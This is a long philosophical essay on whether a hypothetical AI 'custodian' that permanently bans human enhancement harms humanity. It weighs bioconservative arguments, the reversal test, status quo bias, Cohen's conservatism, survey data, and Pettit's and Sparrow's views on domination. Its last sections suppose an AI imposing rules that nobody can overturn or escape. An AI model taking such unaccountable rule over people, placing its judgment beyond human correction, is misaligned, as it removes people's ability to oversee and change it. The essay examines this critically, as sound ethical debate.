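Some opponents of transhumanism think people have an obligation to preserve human nature, whether or not equal rights depend on it. This argument supports more of the ban than the others do, because every forbidden technology changes something that people have always had in common. It also requires an account of what human nature is. Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, asks how anyone could know what belongs to the human essence. A trait isn't essential just because it is common. Most adults can't easily digest milk, but those whose ancestors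 evolved the ability are no less human.

In *Human nature and enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that there is nothing wrong in itself with altering human nature, or even destroying it, because it contains bad characteristics as well as good ones. Fukuyama, who had anticipated part of this argument, thought good and bad traits were so closely connected that nobody could safely remove the bad ones. He thought that people who never felt jealous, for example, would never feel love. Buchanan saw no reason to think that removing some of the bad would endanger the good so much that it would be wrong to try. Jealousy may well be tied to love, but some other bad characteristics, such as dementia, do not seem to support any virtue.

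A bioconservative might answer that people who changed their nature would lose their standard for judging what is good. Buchanan denied this because people already judge human nature by a conception of the good. For example, cruelty seems to come naturally to many children, but adults don't conclude that it is all right.

Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, think such critics can go too far. They reject what they call the Inert View, that the mere fact that a trait is part of people's nature implies nothing about what is good or bad for them. They have a point, because a tiger can live well alone but a child who grew up alone would suffer terribly, and we can't explain why without mentioning what kind of creature a child is. But Groll and Lott do not think this helps the opponents of enhancement. They say that, if anything, it modestly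 supports the other side.

Natural-law theorists, who base ethics on an account of human nature, don't have to reject all enhancement. The New Atlantis' *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* uses such an account to assess possible enhancements. A blanket ban rules out such assessment and keeps dementia and jealousy along with love. One might also want to keep human nature simply because it exists and is valuable, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people should do with valuable things in general.

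People may still fear that posthumans would be less dignified. "Dignity" sometimes means an admirable quality that people have in different degrees, such as composure in trouble. Bostrom borrowed this idea from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai and argued that an enhancement might increase or reduce a person's dignity. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Kolnai himself warned against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagined. Kolnai's warnings may be wise, but they concern only one sort of future. Someone who became more patient and less frightened of death would seem to gain dignity in Kolnai's sense.

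### Doing it yourself

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, argues that an athlete's performance is less her own when drugs help her win. A runner who trains gets better at running by running, and she can understand how her efforts led to the result. A drug improves her body without her having to do or understand anything. The Council thought this was a deeper problem than cheating, which would disappear if the rules allowed everyone to take the drugs. It had a similar worry about drugs that make people happy or proud of themselves when they have done nothing to be happy or proud about.

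This seems to conflict with Sandel's argument. Sandel feared that enhanced people would take too much credit for their abilities, while Kass and the Council feared that enhanced people would deserve too little credit. Sandel noticed the difference and thought his own objection was more fundamental. Both could be right, because people often take credit they don't deserve. But a naturally gifted runner did nothing to earn her lungs, and if that doesn't spoil her victory, it is hard to see why enhanced lungs would spoil it completely.

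Enhancement also need not replace effort. Someone with a better memory would still have to read the books, and in the knapsack experiment, methylphenidate made people work harder. People have also always used other aids. A student who drinks coffee and hires a tutor doesn't understand exactly how either changes her brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* points out that these debates usually restrict the word "enhancement" to biomedical methods, although other ways of improving human capacities raise ethical issues too.

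Kass's argument might matter more under a custodian AI than it does now, because people would do difficult things mainly for the sake of doing them. But people could protect such achievements with rules instead of a ban on enhancement. Powerlifting already has both drug-tested and untested competitions, and lifters can choose which to enter. A ban would make such rules easier to enforce, which is a small benefit.

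The Council's argument about achievement applies only where someone is trying to achieve something. A patient whose cancer is removed by a surgeon has not been deprived of an achievement. Staying alive is not usually an achievement either, so the argument gives no reason to forbid a cure for ageing. Kass opposed such a cure for other reasons, concerning the value of mortality.

### Goods that are good for humans

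In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar defended what he called species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of life are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. If you could turn your dog into a human, it could read novels and understand jokes, but it would no longer care about the smells that now make its walks exciting. It isn't obvious that you would be doing the dog a favour. Agar thinks radical enhancement would do something similar to people. A posthuman might have wonderful experiences that are no gain to anyone who values human ones.

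Agar's argument doesn't depend on posthuman lives being bad or human biology being sacred. If he is right, pitying people under the ban for missing the marvels transhumanists describe is like pitying a dog because it will never read Tolstoy.

Species membership is an odd basis for Agar's worry, because biologists usually define a species by which animals can breed with each other, and that has little to do with what they enjoy. A woman who tripled her memory could still have children with an ordinary man, while an upload couldn't, even though he might still love the same music and the same wife. Agar's worry makes better sense if it is about losing one's attachments, and enhanced people might lose some and keep others.

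Species-relativism is also awkward to use in defense of the ban, because it implies that posthuman goods are valuable for posthumans just as human goods are for humans. A child born posthuman would have nothing to give up, and her life could be very good for her, however strange it seemed to us. So species-relativism greatly reduces the loss from the ban on the person-affecting view but hardly changes it on the total view.

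This argument applies most clearly to uploading and to very large increases in intelligence. It doesn't apply to modest enhancement, which Agar accepts, or to someone who stops ageing at forty and goes on enjoying the same meals and friends. Agar objected to halting ageing for a different reason. He thought people who expected to live for a thousand years would be so afraid of accidents that they would give up many ordinary pleasures, such as driving. Some might, but twenty-year-olds aren't known to drive more carefully than eighty-year-olds, even though they have far more years to lose.

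### Religious objections

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document mainly about AI, criticises transhumanists in a note for treating the body as an obstacle. It holds that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so the body has dignity too. This view counts most clearly against uploading. If people are essentially embodied, someone who scans her brain and discards the rest has misunderstood what she is, and the ban would save her from a terrible mistake. But anyone who doesn't accept this account of the person has to rely on the philosophical arguments about consciousness and identity, which leave the matter open.

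In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, welcomes what technology has done for health. It doesn't condemn every enhancement, but asks for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible". It suspects that transhumanists start from resentment of human life as it is. It fears they will come to regard ordinary people as superfluous, and that humanity will divide into a superior group and a primitive one, much as Fukuyama feared. It adds that every human being is vulnerable and depends on others, and that a disability can be an occasion for wisdom and beauty as well as a limitation.

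That last concern is serious. In a society where parents could design their children, people might treat a girl with Down's syndrome as a mistake that somebody should have prevented. The ban would make this less common, but parents can already screen embryos for the condition, and a custodian might allow that as medicine. However, wanting to improve a body doesn't have to mean resenting it. Doctors can try to cure blindness without despising blind people, and the Church has run hospitals for centuries. Someone could likewise want to keep her parents from growing frail without resenting their bodies.

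The International Theological Commission concludes that humanity does not need "an evolutionary leap" but a saving relationship with God. Pope Leo XIV (2026), discussing transhumanism in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on Catholic teaching, finds the authentic "more than human" in grace. People under the ban could still have both. If Christians are right about the resurrection, the loss is far smaller than transhumanists think, because even an extra 1,400 years would be almost nothing compared with the eternal life that the ban can't take away.

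But the same reasoning would make it almost pointless to cure a child of leukaemia, and the Church plainly doesn't believe that. A Christian can think that earthly life is not the greatest good and still think that having less of it is a loss. Not all Christians reject transhumanism. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, from the blog christiantranshumanism, endorses Leo's view that moral cultivation should accompany new technology, and expresses hope that AI can be a step towards greater human flourishing.

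## Is the preference for unmodified humans a bias towards the status quo?

People might prefer an unmodified humanity for good reasons, perhaps including some that bioconservatives give, or simply because it is the one they already have. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argued that much of the opposition to enhancement may be explained by status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They proposed a way to detect the bias, using the example of a safe and affordable method of raising intelligence. They asked only whether using it would have good long-term consequences, and left open whether it might be wrong for other reasons.

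### The reversal test

Suppose a critic thinks it would be bad if everyone became more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good if everyone became less intelligent. Hardly anyone would say yes. If a change in either direction would make things worse, the present average must be better than any level near it. That could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence. If the critic can't explain why the present average is best, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

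The test relies on the fact that most points on a curve are not peaks. Let *W*(*q*) be how well a society does when its average intelligence is *q*. If the curve slopes upwards at the present level, a small increase in *q* improves things, and if it slopes downwards, a small decrease does. Both changes make things worse only if the present level is at a peak.

Some critics say that making all children more intelligent would benefit nobody, because none of them would gain an advantage over the others. By the same reasoning, lead in the water supply would be harmless if it damaged everybody's brain equally. Other critics fear that more intelligent people would get bored sooner or invent more destructive weapons. But less intelligent people would presumably be less easily bored and worse at making weapons, so these critics need to explain why lowering intelligence wouldn't be an improvement.

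Bostrom and Ord applied the same test to lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy*, Leon Kass's bioethics council suggested that a life might lose some of its worth if its end were too far off. The council recognised that this might be a reason to undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy, which came to about thirty years in the United States. It said that it would not favour doing so, and that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal either. It went no further, after observing that the maximum human lifespan had hardly changed. Bostrom and Ord replied that one can ask the same question about the maximum, and that if 120 years is better than both 110 and 130, somebody should be able to explain why.

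Some opponents of enhancement may pass the test. Michael Sandel objects to parents controlling what their children are like, and he seems to think they already have too much control, so he isn't defending the present level. The test also doesn't support every change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, cars and doorways.

### Four possible answers

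A critic could answer that evolution has already found the best level of human traits. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but less so for intelligence. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, and both drawbacks mattered more before people had plenty of food and caesarean sections. Natural selection also favours traits that help people leave descendants, but these traits may not make them happy or wise. If a custodian AI could make people more intelligent without harming their health, it would already have dealt with the biological trade-offs, and most of this answer would no longer apply.

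Another answer is that changing levels is disruptive and expensive. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching might be more trouble than it is worth. If children became much more intelligent, schools would have to rewrite their courses, and some parents would struggle to keep up with their children. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would go through the disruption once and enjoy the benefits permanently. A custodian could pay for the new courses, though it couldn't remove all the friction within families. But bright children already grow up with less intelligent parents, and few people wish those children were less bright.

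A critic could also say that the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that enhancement could also bring unforeseen benefits. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, it could not have foreseen music or poetry. They add that cleverer people might protect humanity from pandemics and other disasters. A custodian that prevented disasters would make that protection unnecessary, but it would also remove most of the danger from new weapons and medical accidents. People could still be mistaken about which changes would make their lives better, which is a reason to start with a few volunteers.

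The last answer appeals to the person-affecting view. On this view, creating cleverer people does nothing for anyone who already exists, and a very large change to an existing person might replace her with somebody else. Even a medically safe procedure could do this. But this answer gives no reason to refuse smaller changes. Nobody would choose to become slightly less intelligent by eating lead paint, so it is hard to see why becoming slightly more intelligent would not be good for the same person.

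### Poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which takes these answers into account. In their story, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have just invented a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by as much as the chemical lowers it. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone's brain will gradually recover. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then add more of the chemical to the water to stop themselves from becoming more intelligent.

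That would be absurd. But suppose the average IQ was 100 before the accident, and the poison lowered it by ten points while the therapy raised it by ten. Once the poison has gone, the average will be 110, the same as if people had taken the therapy without being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who wouldn't go back from 110 to 100 has a strong reason to think that going from 100 to 110 would have been good in the first place.

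In the story, "the status quo" can mean the present level of intelligence, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or whatever happens if nobody interferes, which they preserve by letting the poison fade. Preserving either usually means leaving intelligence alone, but at the end of the story people can't preserve both. By then they also face the new school courses, the unknown risks and the changes to themselves, and they still don't want the poison back.

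The poison makes the story more persuasive than it should be, though, because putting a toxin in the water seems wrong whatever it does to the average IQ. If the therapy were instead a daily pill, people could return to 100 by stopping. Most would probably go on taking it, but stopping would no longer seem absurd. Bostrom and Ord themselves thought people might have reason to stop in a similar case, where they had taken growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height and the cause of the fall had gone.

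A strict custodian could face the same choice. It might allow the therapy as a treatment for brain damage, then have to decide what to do when the poison faded. If it let people keep the extra ten points, it would be hard to see why it would have forbidden the therapy before the poisoning. The same problem arises with ageing. If pollution made people age faster, a custodian might let them take a drug that slowed ageing back to the normal rate. Once the air was clean, people on the drug would live longer than normal, and nobody would want to take up heavy smoking to prevent that.

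### Evidence from experiments

Psychologists and economists have often found that people favour what they already have. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave each student either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. Given the random assignment, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but around 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that this may not have been a mistake, because the students might have become fond of their mugs.

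Fondness is less likely to explain the results of the experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988). In one experiment, people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. Some read that much of the money was already in one of them and that moving it would cost almost nothing. People were much more likely to choose an investment if the great-uncle had left the money there.

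In another study, two groups of Californian electricity customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other.

| Customers' present service | Chose to keep their own | Chose the other group's |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Some customers may have adapted to their service, for example by buying a generator. But such differences seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

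Part of the bias may come from people's dislike of losses. In a well-known experiment, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers said one response would definitely save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same response as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. People may likewise see the drawbacks of enhancement as losses and its benefits as gains they can do without.

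The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested Robert Nozick's thought experiment by reversing it. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers conclude that people care about reality as well as pleasure. In De Brigard's version, as retold in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man tells you that you have been in the machine all your life and asks if you want to be unplugged.

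De Brigard put versions of this question to 72 American undergraduates. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay in the machine. The figure was 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison. If people cared about reality as much as their answers to Nozick suggest, far more should have wanted to leave. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard suggests that aversion to risk may also affect the answers.

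But students who left the machine would also have lost everyone they knew. Someone who stays for the sake of her children, even simulated ones, isn't simply favouring whatever is familiar. Later surveys were designed to separate attachment to people from status quo bias by asking which life would be best for a stranger. Removing the status quo from that question changed the result by only about 12 percentage points, so the bias seems real but probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

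People who grew up in a future open to enhancement would have biases of their own. Someone used to living for 1,400 years would be horrified by the idea of dying at 80, just as some people now are horrified by the idea of living to 1,400. Neither reaction is good evidence about which life is better.

### Keeping valuable things because they exist

The most important philosophical reply is that favouring what exists isn't always a mistake. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thought people should value such a thing for being that particular thing, as well as for how good it is. They can also value something because of their connection to it, as a widow might value a cheap ring. He added that people should accept some things as given.

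Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have broken up the statue and used the stone to carve an even more beautiful Eve. Many people would want him to leave *David* alone. Cohen thought of humanity in a similar way. He found it "ghastly" to imagine a man steadily replacing defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones. He wouldn't even have wanted genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, because those features are part of what makes humans the particular creatures people cherish.

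Cohen's view avoids a common difficulty for bioconservatives, because he doesn't have to show that human nature is better than other possible natures. If humans had evolved a different nature, he could have defended that one instead. But Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out that future people don't exist yet, so it isn't clear that there is anything in them to conserve. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* suggests supplementing Cohen's view with a reasonable partiality for humanity. Even so, someone could be partial to humanity and still want her grandchildren to be able to remember more.

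Cohen's view might give us a reason to cure ageing. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu describe a man, Edward, who takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him thirty more years. The drugs preserve a valuable person who already exists, along with his hearing, strength and memory, much as repairs preserve an old building. Under the ban, everyone now alive would die and new people would take their place.

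Cohen's view is also a better argument against replacing humanity than against letting some people change. If Michelangelo had enough stone for both statues, carving Eve would not harm *David*. In an open future, some people could become posthuman while others stayed as they were. A conservative might fear that nearly everyone would eventually change and the old ways of life would disappear. A custodian could reduce that danger by protecting communities that wanted to stay unmodified.

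### When is the preference rational?

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He doesn't think that the mere fact that something exists is enough to justify preferring it. Suppose a genie offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, changing road signs and memories to match, at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. In the Bible, God gives Job ten more children after his first ones die. Job, unlike Parliament, has good reason to wish he had kept what he had, however wonderful the new children are.

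A critic of enhancement can therefore give an answer that Bostrom and Ord did not list. Both raising and lowering intelligence might damage valuable things that exist now, such as a culture's way of life. Nebel says this only partly defends the critic's position, because the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh the damage.

Much depends on the size of the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra IQ point is worth 1 to a society, and any noticeable change in average intelligence destroys existing things worth 10. Raising the average by five points would then make things worse by 5, and lowering it by five would make things worse by 15. The present level is better than those near it, so the critic passes the reversal test without being biased. But raising the average by 30 points would make things better by 20, so on these numbers Cohen's principle rules out small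 enhancements and permits large ones. If every extra point instead destroyed things worth 2, no increase would be worth it. Cohen's principle doesn't specify how much weight existing things should get, and Nebel notes that conservatives may disagree about it.

The reason for keeping things may also change over time. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachment to what is in their lives and the pain of losing it. If that is right, people alive now may have a reason to keep their present way of life, but people born into an enhanced society would become attached to that society instead. Cohen's view would then support gradual change rather than keeping humanity the same for thousands of years.

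Nebel warns that people can give the conservative principle too much weight and use it to excuse a preference they already had. He also says the principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm.

If people under the ban said they were happy as they were, that might be only because they had adapted to what they couldn't have. Nebel discusses Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, and trained herself to prefer painting. The change may spare her years of regret, but that doesn't show painting was the better life for her. Likewise, people who knew they could never stop ageing might sensibly learn not to want to, and still be missing something good.

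### How far the test goes

The reversal test is a good reply to anyone who says that every enhancement would make things worse but can't explain why. It is much less useful for estimating how much people would lose under the ban. Suppose one person thinks that society would be best with an average IQ of 110, but only 1% better than it is now. Another thinks that society would keep improving as intelligence rose, until it was a thousand times better. Both would say that slightly more intelligence is good and slightly less is bad, so they would give the same answers to the test.

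Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best value is more likely to fall within a wide range than a narrow one. Someone can consistently think that living to 100 is better than living to 80 but living to 1,400 is not. She might be wrong, but the reversal test wouldn't show it. She would still have a reason to object to the ban, since it also forbids extending life from 80 to 100.

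Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognised. It is hard to apply to uploading, the part of the ban that could matter most on the total view, because the test only works for things that people can have more or less of, and moving into a computer has no obvious opposite.

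## Does it matter that an AI imposes the ban and never lifts it?

Two hypothetical countries forbid the same cure for ageing. In the first, parliament passed the law after years of public argument, and voters can elect a party that promises to repeal it. In the second, an AI made the rule and nobody can overrule it. A 60-year-old woman would go without the cure in either country and die at about the same age. But in the first she could campaign against the law, and her daughter may live to see it change.

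The table separates what people may do from who has the final say.

| | People can overturn the decision | Nobody can overturn the AI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| People may not use the technologies | They go without until they change the law | They go without for as long as the AI chooses (the ban) |
| People may use the technologies | They keep them unless they decide otherwise (the open future) | They keep them for as long as the AI chooses |

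Under the ban, people live fewer years and understand less than they otherwise would. These losses are differences between the rows, while objections to having an AI as ruler concern the columns.

### Freedom under a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit compares three accounts of freedom. According to Thomas Hobbes, you are unfree only if something stops you from doing what you prefer. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin thought every option had to be open to you, including those you don't want. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to remove any of them. The ancient Romans considered a slave unfree even if a kind master let him do as he liked, because the master could withdraw his permission. Pettit sees the same problem today when an employer can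 sack a worker at will. He calls this subjection to another's will domination, and defines freedom as its absence.

If an AI forbids a cure for ageing, a man who has always wanted to die at about 85 loses no freedom on Hobbes's account. On Berlin's, he loses some, because the AI has removed an option, even though he would not have taken it. On Pettit's, he is also unfree when he marries or changes jobs, because the AI could forbid those things tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading of the republican tradition is still contested.

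Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to a superintelligence that wishes people well. He thinks people living under a power are free only if they can challenge its decisions and, ultimately, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would be its pets even if it asked what they wanted and did it. They would have reason to flatter it, and would find it hard to plan while worrying how it might react.

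Sparrow's objection would still apply if the AI lifted the ban, since people would have the technologies only as long as the AI allowed it. Domination is therefore mostly a harm of living under a custodian, and counting it again as a harm of the ban would be a mistake. But if enhancement could eventually enable people to challenge the AI, the ban would also keep them from ever escaping its rule.

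The builders might also have made the AI unable to lift the ban. On Pettit's account, a natural obstacle can limit what people can do but can't dominate them, and a machine with no choice in the matter may be more like such an obstacle than a master. But the ban would still be a human decision, and if engineers wrote it in 2040 and it still applied in 4040, eighty generations would have lived under the choice of people long dead. Sparrow accepts that an AI that could not act against human interests might leave people free, but warns that its fixed idea of those interests might come to differ from theirs.

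In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Luck imagines that people use an AI's inventions to transform themselves, become decadent, and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. It would be better if the AI could stop them, even though it would then dominate them. Parents also dominate their children, and usually should. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to.

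This reasonably defends some custodians, but it doesn't support the ban. In Luck's story, the AI lets people transform themselves and steps in only to prevent a slaughter. He also thinks such a ruler should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding her a little too harshly. Stopping one's own ageing does less harm than either. And children eventually grow up, whereas people under the ban never leave the AI's care.

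How much domination matters depends on what one values. If only well-being counts, domination harms people only by making them worry and flatter their custodian, and they might do little of either once it had behaved predictably for a few generations. If freedom is valuable in itself, people lose something even if they never think about being dominated.

### Could bioconservatives accept such a ruler?

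Some of the arguments for leaving human nature alone also count against an AI that enforces a ban on changing it. Habermas objected to parents who fix their daughter's nature in a one-sided decision that she can't reverse, and a custodian's ban would be the same kind of decision made for everyone. Habermas might still like part of the result, because nobody would design a child. But he also argued that laws are legitimate only if the people they affect could agree to them in free discussion, and a custodian can impose its ban without anyone's agreement.

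Sandel criticised the drive to master human nature and thought parents should accept the children they get. Parents under the ban would have to, but accepting what you can't change takes less humility than accepting what you could. Anyone who deliberately built the ban into an AI would also exert far more control over human nature than a couple who choose an embryo.

Fukuyama wanted democratic governments to regulate biotechnology and to distinguish treatment from enhancement, roughly as the custodian does. He might approve of where the line was drawn but object to an AI imposing it. The ban would spare people from living alongside the posthumans he feared, but they would already be living with a superior being in the AI itself.

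The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, welcomes limits of this kind but objects to an AI imposing them. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building superhuman general-purpose AI, and cites human bioengineering as an area where humanity has already limited itself. He would object even to an AI that treated people well, because "the future would belong to it, not us". He allows that humanity as a whole might one day choose to create wise and powerful benefactors, once it knew how to do so safely.

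Bioconservatives who think altering human nature is wrong in itself could be less troubled by an AI imposing the ban. They may not care who prevents the alteration, just as someone who sees a murder stopped doesn't usually ask who had the authority to stop it. So an AI custodian is hard to reconcile with arguments based on consent or self-government, and easier to reconcile with those based on the value of human nature.

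### Closing an option for good

In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom argued that people may be deeply confused about what is ultimately valuable. He thought that, if so, they should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value".

Suppose enhancement has a 50% chance of making the future better by 100 and a 50% chance of making it worse by 100. Adopting it irreversibly and banning it permanently both have an expected value of zero. If people can wait, find out which is true and then decide, they gain 100 in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 50. Even if the delay makes the future worse by 1, waiting is easily the best choice.

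But people may still decide badly after waiting. If they judge correctly only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 30 before subtracting the losses from delay, and if they do no better than a coin flip, it is worth nothing. The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes a similar objection to the claim that preventing extinction keeps humanity's options open, arguing that long and careful reflection is only one possible future, and perhaps not the most likely. The risk of bad decisions weakens the case for waiting, but it supports a permanent ban only if people will always judge too poorly to be allowed to decide. A custodian could also help them judge well by keeping the peace while they argued and letting volunteers try modifications.

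Whether a ban lasts 200 years or forever matters hugely for humanity but hardly at all for people alive when it begins, because even the shorter ban would make them go without modification to preserve an option that only their descendants could use. A custodian could spare them much of this loss by allowing a cure for ageing at once and delaying only the changes that are hardest to undo.

A temporary ban might also become permanent. Goertzel allowed for renewing his AI Nanny's 200-year term. With a 50% chance of renewal at the end of each term, the ban would last 400 years on average, and with a 99% chance it would last 20,000. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might lock in values and institutions that shape civilisation indefinitely. After eight generations under a ban, people might renew it simply because they had never known anything else.

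Permanently allowing modification can also close options. Nobody has to own a car, but it is hard to live without one in a town built for drivers. If most people had brain implants, employers might stop hiring people without them, and schools might teach too fast for any unmodified child to follow. Parents who would have preferred an unmodified child might feel they had no choice. Some changes would also be hard to reverse. If everyone's descendants became uploads, there might be no biological humans left to choose differently.

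Pettit argues that a society should protect a freedom only if everyone can exercise it at once and it is still worth having when many people do. Nobody has a right to drive on whichever side of the road they like, or to address a meeting whenever they wish, because those freedoms fail this test. He adds that which freedoms pass depends partly on a society's technology. A cure for ageing would probably pass if there were enough room, since one person's health doesn't spoil another's. A drug that people took only to beat other applicants would fail, and so would an unlimited right to copy oneself, because the copies would compete for the same computers. The test supports rules about enhancement that people could revise as they learned more, but not a single permanent ban on everything.

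### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that most Americans would not use these technologies themselves. Pew Research Center asked 2,012 adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120 (*Living to 120 and Beyond*, 2013). A later Pew survey covered more than 4,700 adults (*Americans worried about using gene editing, brain chip implants and synthetic blood*, 2016). In *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), Rainie, Funk and colleagues report on a survey of 10,260 adults, about half of whom answered the questions on enhancement.

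| Technology | Survey | Would want it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment to live to 120 or more | 2013 | 38% | 56% |
| Gene editing to protect one's baby from disease | 2016 | 48% | 50% |
| Brain implant to sharpen the mind | 2016 | 32% | 66% |
| Brain implant to process information faster | 2021 | At most 22% | 78% |

The two questions about implants were different, so the lower figure in 2021 doesn't show that support had fallen. The 48% who would edit a baby's genes might not mind the ban, because they wanted to prevent disease, which a custodian might allow as medicine. TechNewsLit (2022) reports that in the latest survey, 30% thought such editing would be good for society and 30% thought it would be bad.

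The ban would therefore go against what more than a third of American adults want on ageing, and what perhaps a fifth to a third want on brain implants. If 38% of the world's nearly six billion adults also wanted to live to 120, that would be over two billion people, although Americans may not be representative of everyone else.

Many people who don't want longer lives for themselves would still let others have them. In the 2013 survey, only 38% wanted the treatment, but 79% agreed that everyone who wanted it should be able to get it, so at least 41% supported access without saying they would use it. And since 51% thought the treatment would be bad for society, at least 30% must have thought so and still supported access. Only 19% disagreed with access for all, so few Americans may want the custodian's ban. But some respondents may have thought the question was about fairness between rich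 and poor, since two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would get the treatment.

The answers are also unstable. Only 9% gave an ideal lifespan above 100, yet 38% wanted the treatment when the interviewer described it as slowing ageing. Some may have pictured twenty more years of frailty when they answered the first question. More than half had never heard of radical life extension before the call. Among younger adults, 19% chose a lifespan of 78 or less, compared with 6% of people over 65. Part of that gap must come from people who had already passed 78, but some of the younger adults will probably want more time when they reach that age.

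People seem to care a lot about being able to change their minds. Popular Science's *Most Americans Are Still Wary Of Becoming Superhumans* reports that 51% found a permanent brain implant unacceptable, and that people were more open to a reversible one. In the later survey by Rainie and colleagues, about six in ten said implants would be more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off. Anyone who applies the same standard to laws has a reason to dislike a permanent ban.

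### Living side by side

People who disagree about enhancement might agree to live apart. Some communities would change themselves and others would stay as they were, much as the Amish live with less technology than their neighbours. Forethought thinks that different groups may divide up future resources anyway.

Dividing reachable space could give both sides most of what they want. If unmodified communities took 99% of it and emulated minds had the rest, the emulated minds could still have 1% of the life-years in Bostrom's largest estimate, far more than biological humans could have with all of it. Bioconservatives who only want humanity to continue would need no more than a planet or two.

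Many bioconservatives would refuse, because they care about what other people do. In Rainie and colleagues' survey, 63% said that widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be meddling with nature and crossing a line. Someone who thinks it wrong to design a child won't accept it just because it happens in the next valley. They might also be afraid. Pettit thinks free people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and a farmer could hardly do that with a posthuman neighbour who could take his land whenever she liked.

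The unmodified communities might also shrink. If a fifth of each generation left and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, about 11% of the original number would remain after ten generations. Larger families could make up for this, as they have for the Amish.

Transhumanists might refuse for the sake of children born in unmodified communities. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and critics have argued ever since about what those children lost. A boy born in an unmodified community could leave at eighteen and stop ageing then, having lost almost nothing. But if the best ways of raising intelligence work only before birth or in early childhood, he would be too late for them. In that case, a right to leave would protect children's chance of a long life much better than their chance of greater intelligence.

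Someone would have to protect the farmer from his neighbour and make sure the boy could leave. If enhanced people were too powerful for ordinary police, an AI might have to do it. Both communities would then be in the AI's power, though they would lose far less than under the ban.
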